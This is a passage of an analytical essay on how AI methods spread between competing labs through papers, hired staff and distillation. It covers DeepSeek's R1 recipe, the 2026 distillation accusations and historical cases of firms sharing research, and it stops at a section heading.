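The observed lag is probably shorter than the true lag, because leaders release their models late and followers tune theirs for public tests. The true lag may be close to the prediction. Followers may also close some of the gap with efficient methods of their own, or by distillation, which the formula leaves out. The tenfold figure is for total spending, and the gap in research compute may be smaller, because a follower that serves fewer customers can use a larger share of its compute for research.

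Other omissions would make the lag longer. The formula treats a method as equally useful at every scale, and it assumes that a follower can use a method as soon as it arrives. Even a leading lab may need a long time to learn how to use one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning was the cause both times, it took about a year to have its full effect at a second lab with plenty of money and talent.

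The formula also assumes that both labs' compute grows at the same rate. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, the lag would increase by about one month each year. A follower could fall further behind in compute for several years before anyone could see it clearly in benchmark results.

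## How does know-how reach rivals?

The lag formula treated the time a follower needs to get a new method as a single delay. In practice, know-how travels by at least four routes, and each carries something different:

| Route | What passes along it | Typical speed | What it can't carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The method, sometimes with settings and failed attempts | Days to read, months to build into a large model | Data, computing, practical skill |
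| Knowing that something works | Confidence, and often a rough outline | Immediate, followed by months of experiments | The details |
| Staff who change employer | Skill and judgement | Days in California, up to a year in Britain | The old employer's data, code and chips |
| A rival's outputs | Examples of good answers | Days to weeks | The ability to improve by trial and error |

### Published papers

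In December 2024 DeepSeek published a long technical report on its V3 model, covering the network's design, the training set-up and the engineering that kept the chips in use. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes the amount of detail as the striking part of the release.

DeepSeek's V3 report describes multi-head latent attention, a method the company had introduced earlier in 2024. A model writing a long answer keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, which soon take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method compresses them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released seven months after V3, used this method and much of the rest of V3's design.

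A rival probably needs about seven months to put a published method to use in a large model. Its researchers can read the paper in a day, but they then have to test the method and train a model with it, and the training alone may take three months.

### Knowing that something works

A lab can also learn from a rival that publishes very little. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A lab that gives it a 10% chance expects a return of $5 million, so it shouldn't start the project. If a competitor then shows that it can be done, and the lab raises its estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $30 million and the project is worth starting.

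The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain had been an open problem for decades. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a very wide margin. In the contest, research groups predict shapes that have been measured but not yet published. DeepMind gave a talk on the program but published no paper or code until the following July.

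David Baker's group at the University of Washington set out to match it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they had learned from the talk:

- The network starts from raw lists of related protein sequences, not from statistics calculated from them.
- It uses attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, to relate distant parts of the chain.
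- It works on the sequence and on a map of distances between amino acids in parallel, passing information back and forth.
- A final part of the network adjusts the positions of the atoms directly.
- Training adjusts all the parts together, working back from errors in the final shape.

They did not know how the parts of AlphaFold 2 fitted together or which error measure DeepMind had used to train it. They tried many arrangements, and the best one had a third track, for positions in space, that AlphaFold 2 lacked. They called the program RoseTTAFold and released a preprint in June 2021. The final paper appeared on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's.

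RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not reach it. Epoch AI reads average scores of 80% for RoseTTAFold and 90% for AlphaFold 2 from the published chart, where 100% is a perfect match. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute. Baek and colleagues thought their hardware might explain part of the gap, because it limited the size of the models they could try.

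Most groups could not have done this in seven months. Baker's group had built the second-best method in the same contest, so it already had the data, software and experience. The talk also revealed more than the fact that DeepMind had succeeded. It was enough for a good imitation, but matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy took the paper and code. After DeepMind published the full method and code, an academic project called OpenFold trained its own version from scratch and reached the same accuracy.

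### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning and that scores rose with more training and more time to think, but it did not publish the method. It also hid the model's reasoning from users, showing them only a summary that Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* calls brief and possibly untrustworthy.

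DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they made it. They started from the V3 base model and gave it questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward r for being right and for having the required format, and the training algorithm turned the rewards into "advantages":

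A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less so. DeepSeek had published this algorithm, called GRPO, in February 2024. Older methods needed a second large model to judge how well an answer was going, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

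The result was a model called R1-Zero. During training, its score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but it began to check its work and go back over mistakes. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 in several further stages, using readable examples and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025), o1 was ahead on 6 of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models.

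The reasoning stage was surprisingly cheap. Epoch AI estimated that V3's pretraining took 3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost about $5.3 million, and that the first round of reinforcement learning added 6 × 10²³ operations and about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported that all of R1's training after V3 cost $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. These figures exclude failed experiments and salaries.

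The difference between the two estimates also shows what a paper can leave out. The first version of the R1 paper did not give the number of questions and answers in each training step, so Epoch AI guessed them from DeepSeek's earlier work, which implied that the model wrote about 520 million answers. The revised version gives 32 questions with 16 answers each, over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. A lab that relied on the same guess would have planned for about a hundred times as many answers as DeepSeek used.

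DeepSeek also published some failures, which other labs could then avoid. Reinforcement learning did not work on its two smallest models, whose answers became repetitive as they got longer. Scoring each step of the reasoning separately did not give good results either. Other labs could also reproduce the basic effect quickly. Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had used the recipe to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle, spending about $30 on computing, though the result was far from a general reasoning model.

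OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably led DeepSeek to put more people and chips into reasoning, but DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics before then. Epoch AI concludes that DeepSeek had developed most of what it needed for R1 during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in building a good, cheap base model. A lab without a base model like DeepSeek's V3 would have learned the same thing from the announcement but could have done much less with it.

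OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying o1's hidden reasoning. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the last part of pretraining. As further evidence, they trained a small Qwen model from August 2024, before o1 existed, and its AIME score rose to 22%, compared with 8% for the standard version. This account comes from DeepSeek itself, but other groups soon got similar improvements with the published recipe, so copying o1 was at least not necessary.

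Other labs followed o1 within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the idea about two weeks after the announcement. Even if the rumour is true, Anthropic seems to have needed about another year to get the full benefit.

### Staff who change employer

Some know-how is very hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it *tacit knowledge*, and riding a bicycle is the usual example. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed British scientists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None had managed it from written sources alone, and all who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

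Training a large model involves similar skills. An experienced researcher may be able to tell whether a sudden jump in the error comes from a software bug or will pass by itself, and which results from small experiments are likely to hold for large ones. Researchers who move to another lab take this judgement with them, along with their memory of what failed. Anthropic's founders brought both from OpenAI.

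A *non-compete clause* bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. A researcher there can leave one lab and start at another within days, but must still keep the first lab's trade secrets.

In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this rule helped Silicon Valley to overtake the technology companies around Boston, where courts did enforce non-competes. Later research partly supports the argument:

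- **Job changes:** Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the average in their sample of American cities. Workers in other Californian computer clusters moved often too, but those in other Californian industries did not, so the law can't be the whole explanation.
- **Michigan:** In 1985 the state repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that this reduced inventors' job changes by about 8% compared with other states. An accidental change is good evidence, because no industry had lobbied for it.
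- **Investment:** Jessica Jeffers found that when American states made non-competes easier to enforce, established firms with skilled staff invested more, but fewer new firms started.

So bans on non-competes probably help newcomers but somewhat reduce incumbents' investment. But the studies cover ordinary engineers and inventors, and a few hundred people with experience of the largest training runs may behave differently.

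Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts can enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. According to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, two former employees said six-month non-competes were common and some senior researchers had agreed to a year. Employees are paid during this time. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and, Windows Central reports, that it used non-competes "selectively".

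If methods improve sixfold a year, six months of progress is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much compute, and a year to having six times as much. So if a researcher waits six months or a year before joining a competitor, their knowledge of particular methods loses much of its value. General judgement probably lasts longer, which may be why competitors still want to hire these researchers.

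People move to richer labs at least as often as they leave them. Epoch AI puts the pay of early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring spreads know-how well between companies in San Francisco, but much less well between San Francisco and Beijing.

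### Can the courts stop it?

xAI tested this in 2025. It sued a former engineer in August, accusing him of taking trade secrets, and then sued OpenAI in September for allegedly poaching staff to obtain its secrets, including source code. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Brittain (2026), in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, adds that xAI had not alleged any facts showing that these people used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

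xAI tried again with a new complaint, and Lin dismissed it for good in June. Her reasoning, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), was that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. OpenAI said that the engineer never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026).

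The ruling concerned only what xAI had alleged, so it doesn't settle whether secrets changed hands. But it suggests that a lab needs evidence against the new employer, such as copied files that the employer used or asked for. Courts can do little to stop people from using what they remember, especially in California.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation can transfer a great deal from a small amount of text. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 other examples. It then fine-tuned several smaller open models on the full set, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model and for a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

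| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

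MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, and GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level science questions. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH-500 but less than half of it on AIME and GPQA Diamond. At 32 billion weights, distillation worked much better than more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and took far less computation. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, so one pass through them takes about 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion, or 8 × 10²⁰, operations, less than a three-thousandth of the number used in V3's pretraining.

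But distillation added a skill to a student that was already a strong model. Alibaba had pretrained it on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took slightly more compute than V3.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Most labs don't show these probabilities to customers, so a rival can only train on the finished text, which is also called distillation. Epoch AI's essay classes the Qwen experiment as the first kind, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on text. A rival could therefore do the same with any model that shows its reasoning.

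### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service, to train their own models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to build open models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Applied to each lab, that gives:

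| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 130–325 billion |

For comparison, a public set of reasoning examples called OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Lambert thought the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. But DeepSeek's amount is not far below the 4.3 billion tokens in the Qwen experiment, so quantity alone doesn't show whether the effect would be negligible. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers, which would add little text to train on.

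Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, this route is much faster than the others.

In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a still larger campaign. In July the Trump administration said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3, and in September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the US agencies' September advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI overall.

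The Chinese government has replied publicly more often than the companies have. Its commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Alibaba did not answer the same newspaper's request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

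Outsiders can't check Anthropic's evidence, because it comes from the company's own records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and has long supported limits on selling chips to China, so it has reasons to emphasise the problem. But it gave specific numbers, and the low one for DeepSeek, the most famous of the three labs, does not look like an attempt to exaggerate. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers said evidence was lacking in that model's case, and some pointed to its own technical innovations.

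Know-how also flows from Chinese labs to American ones. Thinking Machines Lab could legally use text from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling because Moonshot had released that model openly. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that using GPT or Claude in the same way is prohibited. An American newcomer may therefore find it easier to learn from a Chinese lab than from another American one.

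### How much did distillation matter?

Training on another model's answers probably helps a follower less in 2026 than it did in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, as R1 did from groups of 16 answers. Another model's answers can't replace these attempts, because they don't show what the model being trained tends to get wrong. As labs do more reinforcement learning, more of a model's final performance comes from work that a follower has to do with its own chips.

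In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks that copied examples help most when a lab first enters a field where it has no good data. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Older versions of Claude could still have influenced them.

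Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that examples from frontier models are a useful start but doubts that Chinese labs would slow down much without them. Interconnected, in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects a temporary setback that would be worst for independent labs, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. All three are informed opinions. A real test would train the same model with and without the copied examples, and no accused lab has published such a test.

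### Can any of this offset a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a lab with less compute could keep up with its rivals: inventing better methods, copying the rivals' methods, or training on their outputs. Epoch AI judges each by whether it helps that lab more than it helps rivals with more compute.

| Approach | Why it might favour the poorer lab | Why it might not | Epoch AI's view |
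|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Scarcity rewards efficiency, and risky ideas cost less to try on small runs | Experiments need compute, and rich labs can pay for the best researchers | No advantage, and possibly a disadvantage |
| Copying methods | It saves the cost of the search | Rich labs copy too, and the copy still needs a new training run | Too small to close the gap |
| Training on outputs | The lab that is behind has a stronger model to learn from | Leaders can withhold their best models, and reinforcement learning still needs chips | Narrows the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold |

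A lab can't pass the frontier just by copying methods or outputs, but copying can bring it close enough to overtake the leaders with a smaller invention or more chips.

If copying let followers skip most experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax's share fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and calls the evidence inconclusive.

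The evidence on distillation is also thin. Epoch AI's best general example is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens in this case. The essay's author calls the overall conclusion a weak guess.

Even a modest gain would matter, however. With the growth rates used earlier, a tenfold gap in compute implies a lag of 8.7 months. If distillation doubles the value of the follower's compute, the lag falls to 6.1 months, and if it triples it, to 4.5 months. Those numbers are close to the lags that researchers have measured, but late releases by the leaders and tuning for benchmarks could produce the same result.

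### The Chinese releases since April 2026

Models released after the essay are a fair test of it. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that it ranked alongside OpenAI's roughly two-month-old GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run. In a public ranking of web programming, only Claude Fable was ahead of it. But on the British government's cybersecurity tests, it was at least four months behind.

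Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro followed, lagging by 95 and 64 days at release on Raschka's index. Taken at face value, a 64-day lag implies a less than twofold disadvantage in effective compute, so Moonshot would have made up most of a tenfold gap. The true disadvantage is probably larger, for the reasons already given.

None of these models took the lead, so Epoch AI's main conclusion has held for eight months. But that is a weak test, because the essay did not say how close a follower could come before the conclusion would be wrong. Chinese labs were already competing well for customers who want a cheap, nearly leading model. Moonshot has not disclosed its compute either, so its initial compute gap may have been much smaller than tenfold.

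## Why would a firm give its research away?

When a lab publishes a new method, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that the lab paid for. Moonshot, for example, took much of Kimi K2's design from a free DeepSeek report. Even so, Google published the transformer, DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, and firms in older industries often told their competitors how their machines worked.

A firm often has to choose between giving its knowledge away now and losing it some months later, because selling knowledge seldom works well and secrecy doesn't last long. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) reviews studies showing that companies outside drugs and chemicals usually earn little from licensing their inventions. In 1985 Edwin Mansfield reported that rivals of 100 American firms generally knew how a new product or process worked within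 about a year.

### What the firm gets in return

Letting scientists publish can make them cheaper to hire, because many of them enjoy it and their papers help them find their next job. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much pay they would give up for it. Simply comparing salaries is misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose one biologist could earn $150,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $120,000 at one that allows it, and a less able biologist could earn $100,000 or $80,000. Either would have to give up 20% of their pay to publish. But if only the first chooses to, the job that allows publishing seems to pay $20,000 more.

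Stern therefore asked postdoctoral biologists about all their job offers and compared the offers each person received. Jobs that allowed publishing paid roughly 20–25% less. His sample was small, and people differ a lot in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some were willing to give up publishing for no extra pay. More able scientists wanted more money in exchange, so the right to publish may be most useful for hiring the best people.

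The saving is small for a large AI lab. If a lab employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, a 20% discount on their pay saves it $200 million a year. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so it could easily pay researchers more instead. A newcomer that can't match those salaries has more reason to attract researchers in other ways.

Firms also do research to understand other people's. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this ability *absorptive capacity*. They argued that a firm can recognise and use outside knowledge only if its staff already know something related, and that they learn much of this by doing research. Using data on 1,719 business units of American companies, they found that firms tended to spend more on research where outside knowledge was harder to absorb.

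Strictly speaking, this is a reason to do research, not to publish it, but university scientists may talk more freely to company researchers who contribute something in return. The evidence that public science leads firms to do more research is also mixed. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023) that advances in abstract knowledge by themselves had little or no effect on corporate research, but that people trained at universities helped firms innovate.

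Publishing also builds a firm's reputation, which probably matters most to newcomers, because a company with few customers has little else to show investors. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, for example, OpenAI had hardly any revenue, but it had published its GPT-2 results.

A firm can also publish to stop its rivals from patenting an idea. Patent offices are supposed to grant patents only for new inventions, and an idea that has already appeared in print isn't new. From 1958 to 1998, IBM published a journal largely for this purpose, which was much cheaper than patenting everything itself.

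IBM also used disclosure to set a standard. In the 1990s it worked out how to wire chips with copper instead of aluminium, but it needed new production machines, which suppliers would design only if they could sell them to the whole industry. According to Harhoff and colleagues, IBM gradually revealed more of its process to suppliers and rivals, so that the industry adopted its approach and the machines got cheaper. It kept the most sensitive details secret and began sharing only once it was safely ahead.

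Finally, free research can increase demand for something else the firm sells. Suppose customers will pay $100 for a system that needs both a chip and an AI model. The chipmaker can charge at most $60 if the model costs $40, but up to $100 if good models are free. This gives Nvidia, which sells the chips, a stronger reason to publish AI research than a company selling only models would have.

### When do the gains exceed the cost?

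A firm should publish a method if

G > m × s

Here G is the total value of the gains, m is the extra profit the method earns each month while rivals lack it, and s is the number of months it would otherwise have stayed secret. The time rivals need to build the method into a model cancels out, because they need it whether they learn the method from a paper or from someone they hire.

The following numbers are invented. The method would stay secret for five months. It earns the leader $20 million a month, because the leader has many customers, and earns the newcomer $2 million a month.

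| $ million | Leader, rivals publish | Leader, rivals don't | Newcomer, rivals publish | Newcomer, rivals don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hiring | 30 | 45 | 15 | 25 |
| Reputation | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Improvements by universities | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Rivals' papers in return | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total gain** | 110 | 75 | 40 | 50 |
| **Profit lost** | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Net result** | +10 | −25 | +30 | +40 |

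The newcomer gains more from publishing, mainly because it has little profit to lose, though its total gain is smaller than the leader's whether or not rivals publish.

The fourth row assumes that the leading labs publish only as long as the others do. If one leader stops, the rest lose the benefit of its papers, the net result of publishing turns negative for them, and they stop too. Then none of them gains by starting again alone. The newcomer is too small to affect what the leaders do, so it gets nothing in that row either way. It even does slightly better when the leaders don't publish, because researchers who want to publish have fewer places to go. If these numbers are roughly right, leaders should stop publishing first and newcomers should carry on.

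The result depends heavily on how long secrets last. If they last a year, which is Mansfield's figure, publishing costs the leader $240 million, and the leader should keep its research secret whatever its rivals do. The newcomer loses only $24 million by publishing and should still do it.

A newcomer that thinks it can overtake the leaders also has to count how much publishing lowers its chance of doing so. If five months of secrecy would raise its chance of winning a $2 billion business by three percentage points, publishing costs it another $60 million, which is more than the gain shown in the table. This may be why Safe Superintelligence keeps its methods secret even though it has no sales to protect.

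### Revealing an invention to a direct rival

Harhoff and colleagues turned cases like IBM's into a model. Two competing firms could use an invention, and a manufacturer could make a better version of it for both. If the inventor keeps it secret, it gains δ. If the inventor reveals it, the manufacturer's version is worth (1 + μ)δ to the inventor and γ(1 + μ)δ to the rival. The fraction γ is below one when the invention suits the inventor's own production better. Each firm pays c to adopt the new version, and competition costs each firm a share α of what the other gains from the invention. If the rival adopts it, revealing pays for the inventor when

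(1 + μ)δ − αγ(1 + μ)δ − c > δ

Suppose the invention is worth 100, the manufacturer doubles its value, adoption costs 25 and γ is 0.6. With moderate competition (α = 0.5), revealing earns the inventor 200 − 60 − 25 = 115, so it should reveal. If the inventor loses as much as the rival gains (α = 1), revealing earns only 200 − 120 − 25 = 55, so secrecy is better.

When both firms have come up with similar inventions, they can end up revealing too much. Take α = 0.8 and γ = 0.7, and suppose that a product based on both inventions keeps 85% of its value for each firm. The results are:

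| | Rival reveals | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reveals** | 9 | 63 |
| **Firm stays silent** | −45 | 20 |

Each number is what the firm itself earns. The firm earns more by revealing, whatever its rival does, because the manufacturer then builds the product to suit that firm. So both firms reveal and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 20 each if both had stayed silent.

Competition can therefore push firms towards openness as well as secrecy, if there is a common product or standard to influence. For AI labs, chips and training software play a similar role, because suppliers design them to work well with popular types of model. But the leading labs sell to many of the same customers, so α is probably high for them. A supplier also probably couldn't double the value of most training methods.

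### Do firms do less research when rivals use it?

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer looked for this effect in American industry in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020). They matched about 800,000 scientific papers from 1980 to 2015 to listed manufacturers that employed at least one of the writers. About 70% of the 3,807 firms in their sample published something. Patents often cite the papers they draw on, so they counted how often a firm's own patents cited its papers and how often rivals' patents did. They gave more weight to citations from firms that sold similar products.

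Firms published more when their own patents had used their research, and less when rivals' patents had. In the simplest estimate, 10% more citations in rivals' patents went with about 0.8% fewer papers. But a promising field attracts both the firm and its rivals, which can hide some of the effect. To allow for this, Arora and colleagues used differences in state tax credits for research, which make it cheaper for rivals to invent things without making the field more promising. This raised the estimate to about 1.5%.

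For an average firm in the sample, one more citation of its research by a close rival was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, while one more citation by the firm itself was associated with about 0.3 more. The firm's stock-market value followed a similar pattern.

Much of the use by other companies did the publishing firm little harm, because those companies weren't close competitors. Firms with at least one cited paper received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting for how closely the companies competed. But papers that a firm used in its own patents were about ten times as likely to be cited by other companies, which makes it hard for a firm to publish only the research that rivals don't want.

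Between 1980 and 2015, papers per dollar of sales fell by about 60%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the changing use of corporate science could explain up to 40% of the decline in publications. They multiplied the rise in rivals' citations, about 350%, by their estimated effect of −0.146 to get a fall of about 50%, then subtracted about 12% for firms' increased use of their own research.

That shortcut works only for small changes. A rise of 350% means 4.5 times as many citations, and 4.5^(−0.146) is 0.80, so the fall should be 20%. After the same correction for firms' own use, the net fall is about 13%, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

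The three economists don't claim to have proved cause and effect, even for the smaller changes. Counting papers also can't distinguish a firm that does less research from one that does just as much and keeps it secret. AI labs' research budgets have been growing very fast, so for them only secrecy is a serious possibility.

### Blast furnaces and steam engines

In nineteenth-century Britain, whole industries shared their designs. In 1983 Robert Allen described how ironworks in Cleveland, in north-east England, improved their blast furnaces between about 1850 and 1875. The firms built taller furnaces, going from around 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and blew in much hotter air. Both changes saved fuel. The firms did hardly any separate research. When one needed a new furnace, it tried a slightly different design, and engineers reported the results at meetings and in journals, so the next firm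 could build on them. Allen called this *collective invention*.

Secrets would have been hard to keep, because the same contractors and consulting engineers worked for many firms. Engineers also wanted to make a name for themselves, and some firms owned local ore, which became more valuable as the district's costs fell. The district as a whole became more competitive, but no firm got a lasting lead from a better furnace, and followers could build the latest design without paying for the earlier experiments.

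Cornwall tried both approaches. Its copper and tin mines used steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive there. James Watt's patent on engines with a separate condenser lasted until 1800, and he and his partner Matthew Boulton enforced it strictly. Cornish engineers had ideas for improving the engines but could not freely use them. Bessen and Nuvolari report in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* that fuel efficiency stagnated as a result.

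After the patent expired, most Cornish engineers chose not to patent their inventions. From 1811, *Lean's Engine Reporter* compared the performance of engines at different mines. By the 1840s, the average engine did about three times as much work per bushel of coal as when the reports began. Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that such sharing was a crucial source of innovation in early industry, and that historians had paid too much attention to patents.

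Boulton and Watt lost their lead in Cornwall to local engineers who had learned from their engines. Richard Trevithick, whose unpatented high-pressure engine of 1812 became a model for others, died poor. The mine owners did much better, because they paid for the coal and more efficient engines used less of it. The timing suggests that Watt's patent had held back improvements but doesn't prove it, since better boilers and metalworking would have helped after 1800 anyway.

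Bessen and Nuvolari explain why sharing doesn't necessarily destroy profits. Suppose an old method costs $10 a unit and a new one costs $6, but most producers still use the old method because they don't know how to use the new one. The price then stays near $10, and a firm that finds a way to cut its costs to $5 earns about $5 a unit, whether or not it tells its neighbour. Once everyone has the new method, the price falls to about $6. The firm can then earn $1 a unit by keeping its improvement secret, but nothing by sharing it.

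In Cornwall, the price of copper depended on mines all over the world, so a neighbour's savings made little difference to it. American cotton mills went through both stages. From 1817 they shared designs for power looms while many weavers still worked by hand. A patent licence brought in a one-time fee of $15 per loom, but a mill could earn more than $200 a year by using the loom. By 1833 power looms had replaced hand weaving of coarse cloth. Profit margins fell, open sharing largely stopped and the number of loom patents rose sharply.

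AI labs may have reached the second stage. Before ChatGPT, they had few paying customers to compete for. Now many businesses can switch from one lab's model to another's fairly easily, so a lab that helps its rivals cut their costs risks having to lower its own prices.

### Bell Labs and the transistor

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and its research laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in December 1947. In April 1952 it held a course of more than a week for companies that wanted to make transistors. About 40 companies attended, each paying $25,000 as an advance on royalties. One was Texas Instruments, then fairly small, which began selling silicon transistors in 1954.

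AT&T shared its transistor research partly because it wanted cheap, reliable transistors for its own network, and other companies could help develop them. The US government had also sued it in 1949, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment, so keeping another important technology to itself would have looked bad.

The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement called a consent decree. AT&T kept its telephone business, but it had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge to almost any company and largely stay out of other industries. In a 2020 study, Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared later citations of AT&T's patents with citations of similar patents owned by other companies. The decree increased the number of inventions building on AT&T's patents by about 17%, and young, small companies accounted for much of the increase.

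But the increase came only from outside telecommunications. AT&T still bought most of its telephone equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor with free patents had few customers to sell to. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly until 1984, while newer companies such as Texas Instruments and later Intel came to lead in semiconductors. Free access to the patents helped newcomers in markets that AT&T had to leave open, but not in the one where it controlled the complementary assets. Open AI research might likewise fail to help newcomers if a few companies controlled all the computing and distribution.

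### The graphite measurements of 1940

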